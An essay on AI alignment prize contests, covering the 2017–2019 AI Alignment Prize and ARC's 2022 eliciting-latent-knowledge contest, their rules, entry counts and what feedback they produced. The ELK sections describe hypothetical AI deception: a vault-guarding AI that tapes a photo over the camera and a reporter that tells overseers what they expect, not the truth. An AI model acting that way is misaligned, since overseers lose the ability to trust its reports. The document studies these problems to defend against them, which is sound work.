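# Prize contests as outside feedback on open-ended AI alignment problems

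## What a prize contest can tell a research group

In an AI alignment prize contest, a research group or its funder describes a problem, offers prize money, and lets anyone submit an answer. The UK's AI Security Institute describes alignment research as work on making AI systems do what people intend without causing harm or escaping human control. Alignment groups have run such contests since 2017. In the best known, held in early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, asked for ways to train a model to report what it knows. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000.

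ARC had no test that could certify a winner, so its staff had to read each proposal and think about whether it would work. When the British government offered the Longitude Prize in 1714 for a method of measuring longitude, a ship's crew could at least try a method at sea. It is much less clear what a sponsor learns from a contest without such a test.

### Agendas and open-ended problems

Each group of alignment researchers has its own agenda, meaning a chosen problem, assumptions about it and a planned line of attack. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey by the consultancy Arb Research, lists dozens of agendas. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. It rests on the assumption that, in the limit, a true claim is easier to argue for convincingly than a false one. If that assumption is wrong, the agenda fails even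 if its supporters run their experiments well.

Researchers also disagree about what they are trying to achieve. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three meanings of "alignment": a system reliably does the task its users set, a system does not worsen harmful social trends, and a very capable system does not pursue goals of its own against human interests. These aims can conflict. For example, someone with the first meaning in mind will welcome a method that makes a model invent fewer facts, but someone worried about takeover may object to it because it makes a possibly hostile system more competent.

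Some alignment problems are open-ended, meaning there is no agreed test for whether they have been solved. Suppose a group wants a model that answers honestly. The group can write a thousand questions whose answers people know and count the honest replies. But a model that has only learned to say what people accept would also get a perfect score, so the test can't show what the group wants to know, which is whether the model will be honest about things no person can check.

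*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can safely test a powerful system in a situation where it could do serious harm. Researchers instead study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how much the results carry over. Experts can reasonably differ on that judgement. Other sciences can tolerate bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Physicists, for example, believed in a light-carrying aether until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 forced them to drop it. In alignment, researchers might discover their mistake only when a system causes a catastrophe.

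Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some research by whether a number went up, and some by the questions of ordinary science, such as whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. In fields like philosophy and futurism, they have to rely on "just thinking about it", and Carlsmith considers humanity's record of reaching consensus there much weaker. He puts a lot of alignment work in the ordinary-science group. ARC's 2022 problem was much closer to philosophy.

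### Why outside correction is scarce

A wrong assumption in a research agenda does the least damage when someone outside the group has a reason to look for it and a way to report it. Many alignment groups have few such outsiders. Celia Ford writes in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that the field has moved from universities into companies and non-profits, and that most of the non-profits depend on a few donors. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to work on transformative AI since January 2024. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. ARC is also a non-profit that raises money from donors.

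A donor of this kind usually gives because it already finds the group's worries plausible, so it is poorly placed to notice when one of them is mistaken. Donor-funded researchers also don't need journal papers to keep their jobs. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that researchers outside academia gave him three reasons for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and nobody had the time or desire to write them.

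A group that expects dangerous AI systems within a few years could reasonably decide that journals are not worth the wait. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Machine learning reviewers are also overworked, and some have ChatGPT do their reviewing.

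It is hard to say how much the field loses by this. Safety researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) named insularity and too little independent thought among the movement's mistakes, though they reached no consensus on what the mistakes were. The founders of *An Alignment Journal*, a peer-reviewed journal in preparation, write that informally reviewed safety research often lacks deep expert review unless it is very popular. They have an interest in promoting their journal, but their complaint matches the others. None of these sources includes a count of the bad assumptions that have survived because nobody criticized them.

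Open posting does catch some errors. When Arb Research published its 2025 survey, a reader from AE Studio pointed out that three titles in the entry on that organisation appeared to have been made up by a language model. That reader already knew the real titles and could compare them, but there is no list of true assumptions to check a research agenda against.

### Prizes, grants and peer review

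Economists divide research funding into push and pull. Williams explains in *Innovation inducement prizes* that push funding subsidises the inputs to research, while pull funding rewards the outputs. The difference matters mostly because it determines who bears the loss when the research fails.

- A grant is money that a funder pays in advance for work that a researcher proposes to do. The funder bears the risk of failure. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which announced its first 60 grants in 2026, works like this.
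- A prospective prize is one that a sponsor announces in advance and for which people then do the work. Entrants bear the risk, since those who lose have worked for nothing. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) gives this as an advantage for the funder, who pays only for success. On an open-ended problem the advantage shrinks, because the funder may pay for an answer that only looks like a success.
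- A bounty is a standing offer of a set sum for one specified result. It resembles a prospective prize, but nobody ranks the entries: the sponsor pays whoever delivers. The person who tries bears the risk, including the risk that someone else delivers first.
- A retrospective prize goes to work that was already complete when the sponsor decided on the prize. The Living Library's *The Impact of Innovation Inducement Prizes* calls these recognition prizes and gives the Nobel Prize as the example. The researcher, or whoever paid the researcher's salary, has already carried the risk of failure. The sponsor can still misjudge what the finished work is worth.
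- Peer review involves no award. An editor or a conference sends a manuscript to experts, who assess it and advise whether to publish. The authors bear the risk, in the form of the months they spend on a paper that the reviewers may reject, and the reviewers usually work unpaid.

Williams describes a case where pull funding protected the sponsor, as the theory predicts. In 1992 a group of electric utilities offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on the technical specifications in 1993, but most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 units by 1997. Sales fell short, and Whirlpool never received the prize. The utilities could withhold the money because they had set a sales target in advance to measure whether buyers wanted the refrigerator. Alignment funders have found it hard to choose a comparable numerical target.

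### The 2026 case for paying after the fact

In July 2026, Oscar Delaney proposed in *AI safety prizes* that AI safety donors give more of their money after the work is complete. This includes both prospective and retrospective prizes. His basic argument is that funders then pay only for work that proved valuable.

Delaney names three conditions under which prizes work well. The winner should be hard to predict, because otherwise the funder could give that person a grant. A valid solution should be easy to verify. The sponsor should also want publicity and be able to get it, since a prize that brings reputation draws more effort than the cash alone would. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reports a similar rule of thumb from the policy literature, that prizes are most useful when the goal is clear but the way to reach it is not. It also found relatively little evidence on how to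 design a prize well, so these conditions are closer to informed common sense than to research findings.

He adds some reasons that apply to AI in particular. If a donor's investments are growing fast, a prize paid later costs far less than a grant today, perhaps less than half. A reader objected that this works only if the donor expects better returns than the researcher. If both can double their money in a year, a £2 million prize next year is worth no more to the researcher than £1 million now. The objection seems right, and the later prize is probably worth even less to a researcher who has rent to pay.

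Delaney also suggests that advanced AI could later do the judging and spare scarce experts, but this is doubtful for open-ended problems. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training a system on human approval does not teach it to be correct on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, and judging an alignment proposal looks like such a task.

His list of drawbacks is longer:

- A large prize with badly written winning conditions invites entrants to satisfy the wording and miss the purpose.
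- Even a well-written prize can pull people away from more important work.
- Competitors have a reason to hide early results, failed directions and useful tools, so they repeat one another's work. Delaney's remedy is to pay smaller prizes for partial results or promising failures, on condition that the entrants share them.
- Some of the people best able to do the work are too poor or too cautious to work for months on the chance of a prize. He suggests combining prizes with grants.

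The drawback most relevant to alignment is the difficulty of judging. A sponsor who cannot specify what a solution looks like can use discretionary judging, in which a panel of experts decides by its own assessment. Delaney notes that this makes more work for the judges and rewards entrants who guess what the judges like to hear. A scored contest instead ranks entries by a fixed measurement. He thinks scoring could work for AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are hostile, and for some problems in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He is pessimistic about alignment itself because he doubts that anyone can specify a solution, even to a narrow part of the problem, in enough detail for a technical prize.

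By his own conditions, then, an open-ended alignment problem is a poor subject for a prize. The winner may well be unpredictable and the publicity available, but nobody can easily verify the answer. If a contest on such a problem is worth running, it must be for some reason other than buying a solution.

### Three jobs for a contest

A contest can test an agenda, collect ideas, or find people. Organisers often hope for all three, but each needs a different design, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

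A contest is hardest to use as a test, because a test requires a result that the organisers would count against themselves. Before the contest opens, they should be able to describe an entry that would make them drop an assumption, change the problem or give up their line of attack. Many natural designs leave no room for such an entry. Suppose a group believes that a certain problem is both central and hard, and offers money for solutions. If every entry fails, the group concludes that the problem is as hard as it thought, and if one succeeds, the group has made progress. Either way, the group doesn't learn whether the problem was central. To find out, it would have to offer prizes for arguments that the problem does not matter, or that a solution would not help, and then take the winning arguments seriously.

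Open Philanthropy came closer to this in the contest it ran on its own views about AI, which offered money to people who could change its judges' minds. According to the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page, judges assessed how well an essay uncovered or clarified considerations that changed their beliefs about the set questions. But this relied on judges noticing and admitting that their beliefs had changed, and the published criterion did not specify how large a change would mean that the funder had been wrong.

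Collecting ideas is much easier for the organisers. One good entry is enough, and the bad ones take up only the time spent reading them. Verification also matters less, because the group can test a promising idea over the following months.

A contest can help a research group find talented people even if every entry is wrong, because an entry shows how someone thinks. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI alignment research links*, urged technical people to spend time on ARC's contest even if they thought they were very unlikely to win or get a job at ARC, because they could use it to get into the subject without any background in alignment. When Delaney posted his essay to a discussion forum as OscarD (2026), a commenter named Austin replied that prizes are "great at surfacing talent". Austin's example was an essay competition run with the publication ChinaTalk, which he thought had later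 hired the winner as an editor.

Organisers who want recruits should make entry easy and hand out many small awards. Those who want to test their agenda would do better with a few well-informed critics and enough money to pay each of them for several weeks of work. A contest could easily bring in good new researchers without testing the agenda.

### Where the feedback can fail

A contest meant as a test can still fail to deliver criticism, depending on who enters, how the organisers frame the question, who judges, and whether the organisers publish the results and act on them.

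Who enters a prize contest depends partly on how much effort the organisers make. Austin thinks people who like prizes underestimate the work of chasing possible entrants, making it easy to take part and replying quickly, and overestimate the effect of a large sum of money. He thought a blog's book review contest had been better at finding good writers than Open Philanthropy's highly paid prizes had been at their own task, though this is one person's impression. Attracting the right entrants is harder than he describes when a contest is meant to test a research agenda, because the people best able to say that the agenda is mistaken are often established researchers with other things to do. Krueger told Ford that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". An academic who thinks so has little reason to write a careful entry for a small chance of a prize, and the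 organisers cannot tell whether that academic stayed silent out of agreement or lack of interest.

A contest's framing can exclude some objections. For example, a researcher who takes alignment to mean avoiding social harm, in the sense that Jha and colleagues describe, may think a contest about hostile superintelligence addresses the wrong problem, but the rules may make any entry that argues this ineligible. Delaney advises sponsors to specify exactly what they want so that entrants cannot game the wording, but each detail the organisers fix is also an assumption that entrants must accept.

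The organisers are the obvious judges because they know the problem best, but they also have the most to lose if an entry shows the agenda to be wrong. Adding judges helps only if the new judges make different mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues warn that researchers share biases, so judges from the same small community may agree and all be wrong. Judges from outside that community bring new doubts but may miss technical points. Even expert reviewers of ordinary papers often disagree.

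Finally, the organisers have to publish the entries they received and act on them. When a contest serves as a test, the reasons entries failed are as useful as the winning entry, because they let outsiders check whether the judges had good reason to reject an idea. Whether the organisers then acted on the result is harder to establish. Williams points out that judging any prize means estimating what would have happened without it, and that there was very little evidence for doing so when she wrote. A research group similarly has to ask whether it would have changed its mind without the contest. It could make this much easier to answer by writing down, before the first entry arrives, what it believes and which results would change that.

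## The AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019

In November 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, and Vladimir Slepnev, a regular contributor to the forum LessWrong, offered $5,000 for publicly posted work that advanced the understanding of AI alignment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded ARC, funded the prize. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) said that no organisation backed it and that more rounds would follow if the first went well. Three more rounds followed, making this the first alignment contest to last. The organisers closed it in January 2019.

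### What counted as an entry

The organisers accepted written entries of any length. An entry had to be the entrant's own work, appear online for the first time during the round, and contain novel ideas about alignment. The organisers welcomed technical research as well as philosophy and strategy, including work on social, economic and political questions. They ruled out general AI research, and work on the dangers of existing machine learning systems unless it bore on future systems smarter than people.

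The three men judged the entries without a published rubric, and Christiano had the final say. Entrants had to infer the standard from the winners, as Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, advised them to do. The judges could award a prize to a proposal they disagreed with. John Maxwell won $2,000, for example, and Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2018), said in *Announcement* that the judges "aren't fans of John's overall proposal" but found the philosophical ideas around it intriguing.

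The prize was nominally prospective, but some of the winning work was well under way before the round opened. The top prize in the second round went to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a 67-page paper on the ways a learning agent's goals can diverge from its designers' goals. One reader asked why the judges should pay for a paper already in progress if the aim was to stimulate work that would not otherwise exist. Christiano answered that he wanted a world where good alignment work reliably earns money. He thought that if the judges paid only for work the prize had caused, every winner would have to make up a plausible story about how the prize had caused it. His point about incentives seems right to me, but paying for work already under way makes the list of winners poor evidence of what the prize produced.

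### The four rounds

The first round went much better than the organisers expected. They received over 40 entries and tripled the prize money to $15,000. Later rounds drew fewer people, according to the counts on LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* page.

| Round | Entry period | Entries | Prizes | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November to December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | mid-January to 1 April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
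| 3 | mid-April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | mid-July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

The same page gives the total as $50,000, but its own figures for the rounds add up to $60,000.

Entries fell more steeply per month than in total, from about 20 a month in the first round to fewer than two a month in the fourth, because the first round was open for only two months and the last for more than five. The drop from 37 to 12 in the middle is less certain. Mowshowitz and Slepnev counted participants in the third round, while the organisers counted entries in the others, and some people sent in several pieces at once. In the second round, Slepnev accepted four posts by Scott Garrabrant as one entry. If the organisers did not always combine submissions this way, part of the drop comes from the change in what they counted.

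### Three winners and what became of them

Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, won the first round with a blog post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Garrabrant separated four ways in which this happens. Suppose a school uses exam marks to measure learning:

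- The pupil with the very best mark probably also had some luck that day, so picking the top mark partly picks luck.
- A teacher who simply raises everyone's marks does not raise anyone's learning.
- Marks may track learning well across the ordinary range and stop tracking it at the extremes.
- A pupil who knows that marks matter may cheat.

The judges wrote that the law was widely known but that this new way of breaking it down seemed very valuable. David Manheim reported in the comments that he and Garrabrant had formalised part of the post in a paper, which came out in March 2018. The post is also the clearest case of the prize leading someone to finish a piece of work. Garrabrant said that it had sat in his drafts folder for months, about 20 percent written, and that he would probably not have finished it without the prize. He also said that finishing it had started him writing in public.

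Vanessa Kosoy, also of MIRI, won the $7,500 first prize in the third round for an essay that set out her research agenda. She wants to use learning theory, the mathematics of how well a learner can do with limited data, to prove guarantees about agents that learn what people want. According to Mowshowitz and Slepnev, the essay was most important for explaining why she was working on her chosen problems, concretely enough "to encourage productive debate and disagreement". Kosoy later said that without the prize she would probably have written it much later or not at all, because she was reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems. ALTER, a research non-profit, later offered $50,000 for the best contribution to the agenda submitted before October 2023.

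Alexander Turner was a student when he won second prize in the third round for proposing whitelisting, in which an AI may cause only side effects on an approved list. He had worked on the idea for perhaps five to ten hours a week, on walks and in dull classes, alongside his studies and research on designing molecules. In the fourth round he won a first prize for a different approach to the same problem, which penalizes actions that change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. His case is the best evidence that someone without a paid job in the field could win.

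Garrabrant and Kosoy each won three prizes and Turner won two, so together they won eight of the seventeen. Garrabrant's three include a first prize in the final round that he shared with Abram Demski.

### Why it ended

In January 2019, Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote in *Announcement* that participation had slowed from round to round and that the prize was not worth continuing in its current form. Readers asked why, and the argument in the comments is more informative than the announcement.

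Slepnev thought the prize offered little money or prestige. He wrote that people don't usually work for a chance of money unless the sum is "stupidly large", and that prestige is hard to create for anyone who doesn't already have some. The prestige also shrinks as entries fall, which discourages people from entering the next round. He had suggested closing the prize, and said his main reason was that a project without growth is not fun to work on, even for an important cause. He had no good ideas for making it grow. LessWrong lists prestige and the organisers' time as the two bottlenecks.

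Commenters and organisers offered several explanations for the decline:

- Slepnev's own view was that novelty had drawn people to the first couple of rounds and then worn off.
- One commenter guessed that about 30 newcomers had tried their hand early and given up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. This commenter had felt the same way in the second round.
- Others said that the winners were mostly established people who would have done the work anyway, so that it no longer seemed worth submitting anything. One of them had considered entering, but expected to need about a month of work to have a chance, and had a full-time job.
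- Another thought the organisers had stopped too early. People plan months of research around a reward only if they trust that it will still exist when they finish, so a sponsor should commit in advance to keep awarding prizes for some time. This commenter thought it might take more than a year of prizes before promising researchers responded.

A different complaint was that the money could do more elsewhere. One commenter thought AI safety camps, where newcomers work together on research projects, were significantly more effective, but gave no figures.

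The entry counts are some evidence against the idea that a modestly larger purse would have helped, because the guaranteed minimum rose from $5,000 to $10,000 after the first round and entries did not rise with it. One reader, arguing against closing the prize, said that fewer entries mean better odds for each entrant, so the numbers ought to level off somewhere above zero. The average payout per entry did rise, from about $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the fourth, yet the fourth round drew only ten entries in more than twice the time. However, entrants could not know their odds in advance, and the drop from twelve entries to ten might be the levelling off that the reader predicted.

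The counts do much less to separate novelty from discouragement, since both predict a fall. The timing perhaps slightly favours discouragement, because the large drop came just after the organisers had given the top prize to a long technical paper and two more prizes to previous winners. But the novelty could also have lasted for two rounds. The first rounds may instead have used up a stock of half-finished drafts like Garrabrant's, a possibility that nobody in the discussion seems to have raised and that would produce the same four counts as the other two.

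To tell them apart, one would need to know who entered each round, especially whether people who lost in the first round entered again. The organisers had that information in their inboxes. One commenter suggested surveying applicants, which would have taken little effort. Outsiders could not count returning entrants themselves because cousin_it had declined to publish a list of all the entries, saying that much of the prize's value came from drawing attention only to the winners. That policy is reasonable for a prize that recognises good work, but it made the prize much harder to learn from.

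The counts also don't show whether a much larger prize would have worked. Slepnev suspected that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. ARC's 2022 contest paid out far more and drew far more entries, but it also differed in posing a single defined problem and having a research organisation behind it.

### What feedback anyone received

Most of the feedback went from the organisers to the entrants. Slepnev sent many emails about individual entries and found that he was mostly repeating the same point. Entrants would build a proposal out of notions such as empathy, respect or human values, as if engineers could already implement them, when nobody knows how they work inside. He also did not think it safe to have a neural network imitate such a notion, even if the imitation passed many tests. This feedback was useful to beginners. The organisers also learned something about how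 newcomers misread the problem, though they probably knew that already.

Entrants valued the attention. Maxwell wrote that comments which engaged with his work could be almost more rewarding than money. Another LessWrong user said the prize had moved him to put real effort into alignment, and guessed that he was responding to the message that serious researchers wanted input from amateurs. But there seems to have been little public discussion of the entries. Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, regretted not having commented more, and explained that the entries were so long and serious that he felt he had to set aside a chunk of time first.

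No research group learned from the prize whether its agenda was sound. The organisers asked for good ideas about alignment in general, so no entry could count as a negative result for anyone. An essay showing that a popular approach was hopeless could have won, but it would have competed with work on decision theory and side effects, and nobody had promised to act on it. Mowshowitz promised to write up his lessons within a month, which might have helped other funders run better contests. He asked readers to pester him if he didn't, and they did several times, but a commenter who later looked through his posts could not find the write-up.

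In the spring of 2018, Christiano ran a separate contest that came much closer to testing a research agenda, offering $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach, iterated amplification, was doomed. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and passing them to copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the person and copies working together, but faster, and repeat the process with this better assistant. The hope is that each assistant remains as well-meaning as the original person.

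Christiano already knew of many possible problems, so he wanted an objector to take a single problem, go through the natural ways of fixing it, and show that they all fail. He paid Wei Dai $5,000 for points about how hard it would be for an assistant to learn to accept correction when it sees only small pieces of a task. Eric Langlois received $3,000 for an argument that protecting the system from malicious inputs would be harder than it looked, and William Saunders received $2,000 for a clear explanation of a design constraint that should make people less optimistic.

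These criticisms addressed a particular plan and reached Christiano, who could change it and was also the only judge. He had warned entrants that the contest was not meant to be fair, because he had not explained his ideas clearly enough for an outsider to refute them easily even if they were wrong. Afterwards he said the process had clarified his thinking and shown him where he needed to communicate better, but he did not say he was giving up the approach.

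## The problem and rules of the 2022 prize for eliciting latent knowledge

In 2018 Christiano had paid people to explain why his plan would fail. By January 2022 he was running his next contest through ARC, which consisted of him and Mark Xu, and offering money for a missing piece of a new plan. That piece was a solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had set out the problem the month before, and entrants had to work through a good part of that long technical document to write a sensible entry.

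### The vault

Suppose an AI runs a vault that holds a diamond, because the vault has too many sensors and traps for a person to operate. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People watch and rate the forecasts. A search procedure then looks for actions whose forecast footage people would rate highly.

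The search therefore favours whatever looks good on camera. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake gets the same rating as a plan that stops the thief. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a simulated thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The AI may be able to stop him, but training gives it no reason to, because the people rating the result see a diamond and reward it. Christiano and his co-authors did not want to rely on adding more cameras, because a capable enough system might defeat them all, and because they disliked the idea of an owner in an arms race with his own security system.

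However, if the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after the thief has taken the real one, something in its internal computation has to reflect the photograph on the lens. This information is the latent knowledge. ARC proposed attaching a reporter, a component that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. With an honest reporter, the owner could reject a bad plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

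ARC thought ELK mattered for much more than its example of guarding a diamond. Christiano and his co-authors sketched a way to build a reward that a powerful AI could safely maximize, and they judged that solving ELK was much of the difficulty.

### Why human labels cannot pick out the honest reporter

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything that happens and write down the correct answers. Developers train the reporter to match those answers and hope it stays honest when a stronger AI does things nobody can follow.

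To see how this might go wrong, ARC assumed that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Someone who fixes the values of a few variables can calculate probabilities for the others, and this calculation is known as inference. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". Two quite different reporters could then emerge from training:

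- The direct translator reads the predictor's variables and converts them into the person's. If the predictor has the diamond in the robber's pack, the direct translator answers that it is gone.
- The human simulator looks only at the footage and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. If the footage shows a diamond, it answers that the diamond is safe.

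The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people can tell what happened, and the training set contains only such cases. Training adjusts the reporter to reduce the loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. If the labels are correct, both reporters have a loss of zero, so training doesn't favor either one. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 examples out of 10,000, the direct translator's answers to those 10 are marked wrong, while the human simulator copies the mistakes and still has a loss of zero.

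Better labels do not rule out a bad reporter. If a clever operator runs the vault herself, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the footage truthfully, a reporter that imitates the observers will do badly. But she can only use tricks that people can think of, and a reporter could match her labels perfectly by checking for all of those tricks, as a very thorough person would. It would still call the diamond safe when the AI later used a trick that no person could have thought of. ARC also considered letting AI assistants teach people more about the world, but objected that teaching people everything the predictor had learned might take far more computation than training the predictor. ARC wanted a method that added only a little to the computation needed for training.

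### Builder and breaker

ARC examined each idea through a game between two roles. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people reason. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may then look for a contradiction in the breaker's world or argue that training would still find the good reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker tries another world. Otherwise, the builder needs another strategy.

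ARC wanted a strategy that works in the worst case, however the model reasons internally. A single coherent counterexample from the breaker therefore defeats the builder's proposal, even if it is unlikely to occur. For example, a real AI is unlikely to be one tidy Bayes net, but it could reason that way at least some of the time, and ARC thought it would be strange for a sound method to fail on a Bayes net and succeed on messier systems.

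The breaker must describe a case in which the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. Borderline cases do not count, such as a poor answer about whether a diamond is still the same one after someone has replaced its atoms one by one over many years. ARC had no formal definition of what it means for a model to know something, and Christiano and his co-authors wrote that until someone solved the problem "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They did not think the lack of a definition mattered yet, because the strategies tried so far had failed too clearly for anyone to need one.

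There are two main arguments for such a severe standard. The first is that a method that relies on people catching the AI out may stop working soon after AI systems surpass people, perhaps too quickly for anyone to replace it. The second is that the standard makes research faster. Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) points out that alignment theory has no natural way of telling whether an insight matters, so people can spend years on fake progress. If any conceivable failure is enough to reject an idea, researchers can propose and reject ideas within a day.

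The drawback of this worst-case method is that it rejects strategies that might work well on real systems. ARC did not claim that its counterexamples would come up in practice, and it said that an honest reporter might be easy to train, but it preferred not to depend on that hope. This seems a reasonable argument for doing some worst-case research, but a much weaker one for expecting the important problems to lie in the worst case.

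Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year that would change ARC's picture of the problem. He did not say which contest entries would change these estimates.

### One strategy and its counterexample

One of the strategies in the 2021 document penalizes computation time. The human simulator has to reason through a person's whole picture of the world to answer even one question, while the direct translator only has to look up an answer that the predictor has already worked out. So the builder suggests training the reporter to minimize

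L + λT

where L is the loss on the labelled answers, T is the time the reporter takes to answer, and λ sets how heavily slowness counts. Both reporters have the same L, so training should pick the faster one.

The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. Suppose, with invented figures, that simulating a person always takes 10 million steps and that the translator must consult one in every thousand of the predictor's variables. With a billion variables, the translator needs a million steps, so the penalty selects it. With 10 trillion variables, a size ARC mentions, the translator needs 10 billion steps. The human simulator is then a thousand times faster, so the penalty selects the wrong reporter.

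The builder can reasonably respond that the simulator's 10 million steps are not really fixed, because some of the inferences a person might try to make are extremely hard, and the simulator does better the more computation it uses on them. The translator can instead reuse work the predictor has already done, and this advantage might grow with the size of the predictor.

The breaker then asks whether the simulator needs to solve those hard problems to get a perfect score in training. Reading an encrypted message, for example, is a very hard inference, but the predictor cannot do it either, so the translator has no advantage. The breaker can therefore describe a world where every training question needs only easy inference. The computation needed to simulate a person then stays fixed, and a large enough predictor makes the translator slower than the simulator.

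ARC considered this one of its less secure counterexamples because it could not rule out that a cleverly chosen set of training questions would still favor the translator. It left this possibility for further research.

A worked example in an appendix uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The predictor models every cell, but the people see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they recognise objects by how those counts change. To detect an object, the translator needs its exact pattern of cells and has to check each one. The simulator needs only a model of how such objects usually behave. As the objects get larger, the translator's task grows in proportion to the number of cells and the simulator's grows more slowly. Eventually the translator is both longer to describe and slower to run than the simulator, so neither a complexity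 penalty nor a time penalty favours it.

### What an entry had to survive

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* turned this game into a contest. It listed nine features of the worlds that had defeated earlier strategies, and an entry had to work in a world with all nine:

1. The predictor's picture of the world may differ so much from people's that the rules for translating between them are extremely complex.
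2. The people's Bayes net may be simpler than the predictor's by any margin.
3. The predictor's net may be of any size, and each human concept may depend on a fixed share of it, so that translation takes any amount of computation.
4. The human simulator may find it easy to reason well enough to match the translator on every question a person can think of. ARC allowed that a contestant might invent a trick for generating harder questions.
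5. A model may be able to work out what people will believe before it works out the truth. A robber who has rigged the camera may not yet have stolen anything, but it is already certain that people will think the diamond is safe. If training rewards early answers, the reporter may learn to say "safe" at that point.
6. The predictor's net may be huge and still have a very short description, as simple physical laws can describe vast numbers of atoms.
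7. Some actions may lead to tampering that the predictor foresees and that looks entirely innocent to people.
8. After the tampering, there may be nothing anyone can do to reveal it, for instance because the camera feed is now a convincing simulation.
9. Undetectable tampering may have nothing in common with detectable tampering that a person would recognise.

Entrants could also argue that some of these features were impossible or inconsistent with one another. This was the only explicit invitation to dispute ARC's picture of the problem, and it did not cover arguments that the features were merely improbable.

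ARC also gave entrants advice besides the list. It suspected that better training data would never be enough and that a solution would have to include a penalty based on the model's internal structure. It would still consider entries that looked only at behaviour, but would hold them to a higher standard. Entrants could be vague if they also supplied a counterexample to the whole family of ideas they described. Otherwise, ARC wanted enough detail to know how it would implement the proposal. This advice probably saved many people from pursuing approaches already known to fail. It also pushed entries toward the approaches ARC already favoured, so receiving many such proposals would be poor evidence that outsiders had independently reached the same view.

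### Money, feedback and deadlines

ARC promised $5,000 for any proposal that handled all the existing counterexamples, so that the breaker would need to specify something new to defeat it. It offered $50,000 for a proposal that it had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or required a new idea to break. It offered amounts in between for promising ideas it had already considered, new counterexamples, and work that clarified the problem or was interesting in some other way. Someone with several proposals would receive at least the prize for the best one, but perhaps not much more.

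The standard for winning could rise during the contest. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC might publish the idea, credit them and add a counterexample, which every later entry then had to handle. Someone who submitted an idea in early January could therefore win $5,000, while someone who thought of the same idea in February might get nothing. This is a sensible way to avoid paying for the same idea repeatedly, but it means that a prize reflects the date of an entry as well as its quality.

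ARC applied the same principle to existing work. It announced retrospective prizes for four proposals, by David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000), and added counterexamples for them to the list.

Entrants could email an outline before writing a full proposal. If there was time, ARC would tell them whether it qualified, might qualify with changes, was hard to understand, was unlikely to qualify, or definitely did not. ARC also promised to try to answer every clarifying question in public, however basic. The 2018 judges had also sent entrants a good deal of feedback, but ARC's entrants could get it before spending weeks on an idea that would not qualify.

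ARC first planned to judge entries as they arrived until the end of January, and said it might stop earlier or later depending on how many came in. One reader replied that this made it risky to spread the work over several weeks, since the contest might close before the entry was ready. ARC later set the deadline at 15 February. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, it judged everything that had arrived before 14 January as a first batch, and people could still send promising ideas after the contest closed.

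ARC stated that it awarded prizes at its discretion and that the rules of the game were not fully precise, so entrants could not appeal to their exact wording. The same small group wrote the list of counterexamples, decided whether an entry had escaped it, and judged whether the entry was promising. The list still made the contest look a little like a scored one, and the standard was much clearer than the AI Alignment Prize's.

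### What a win meant

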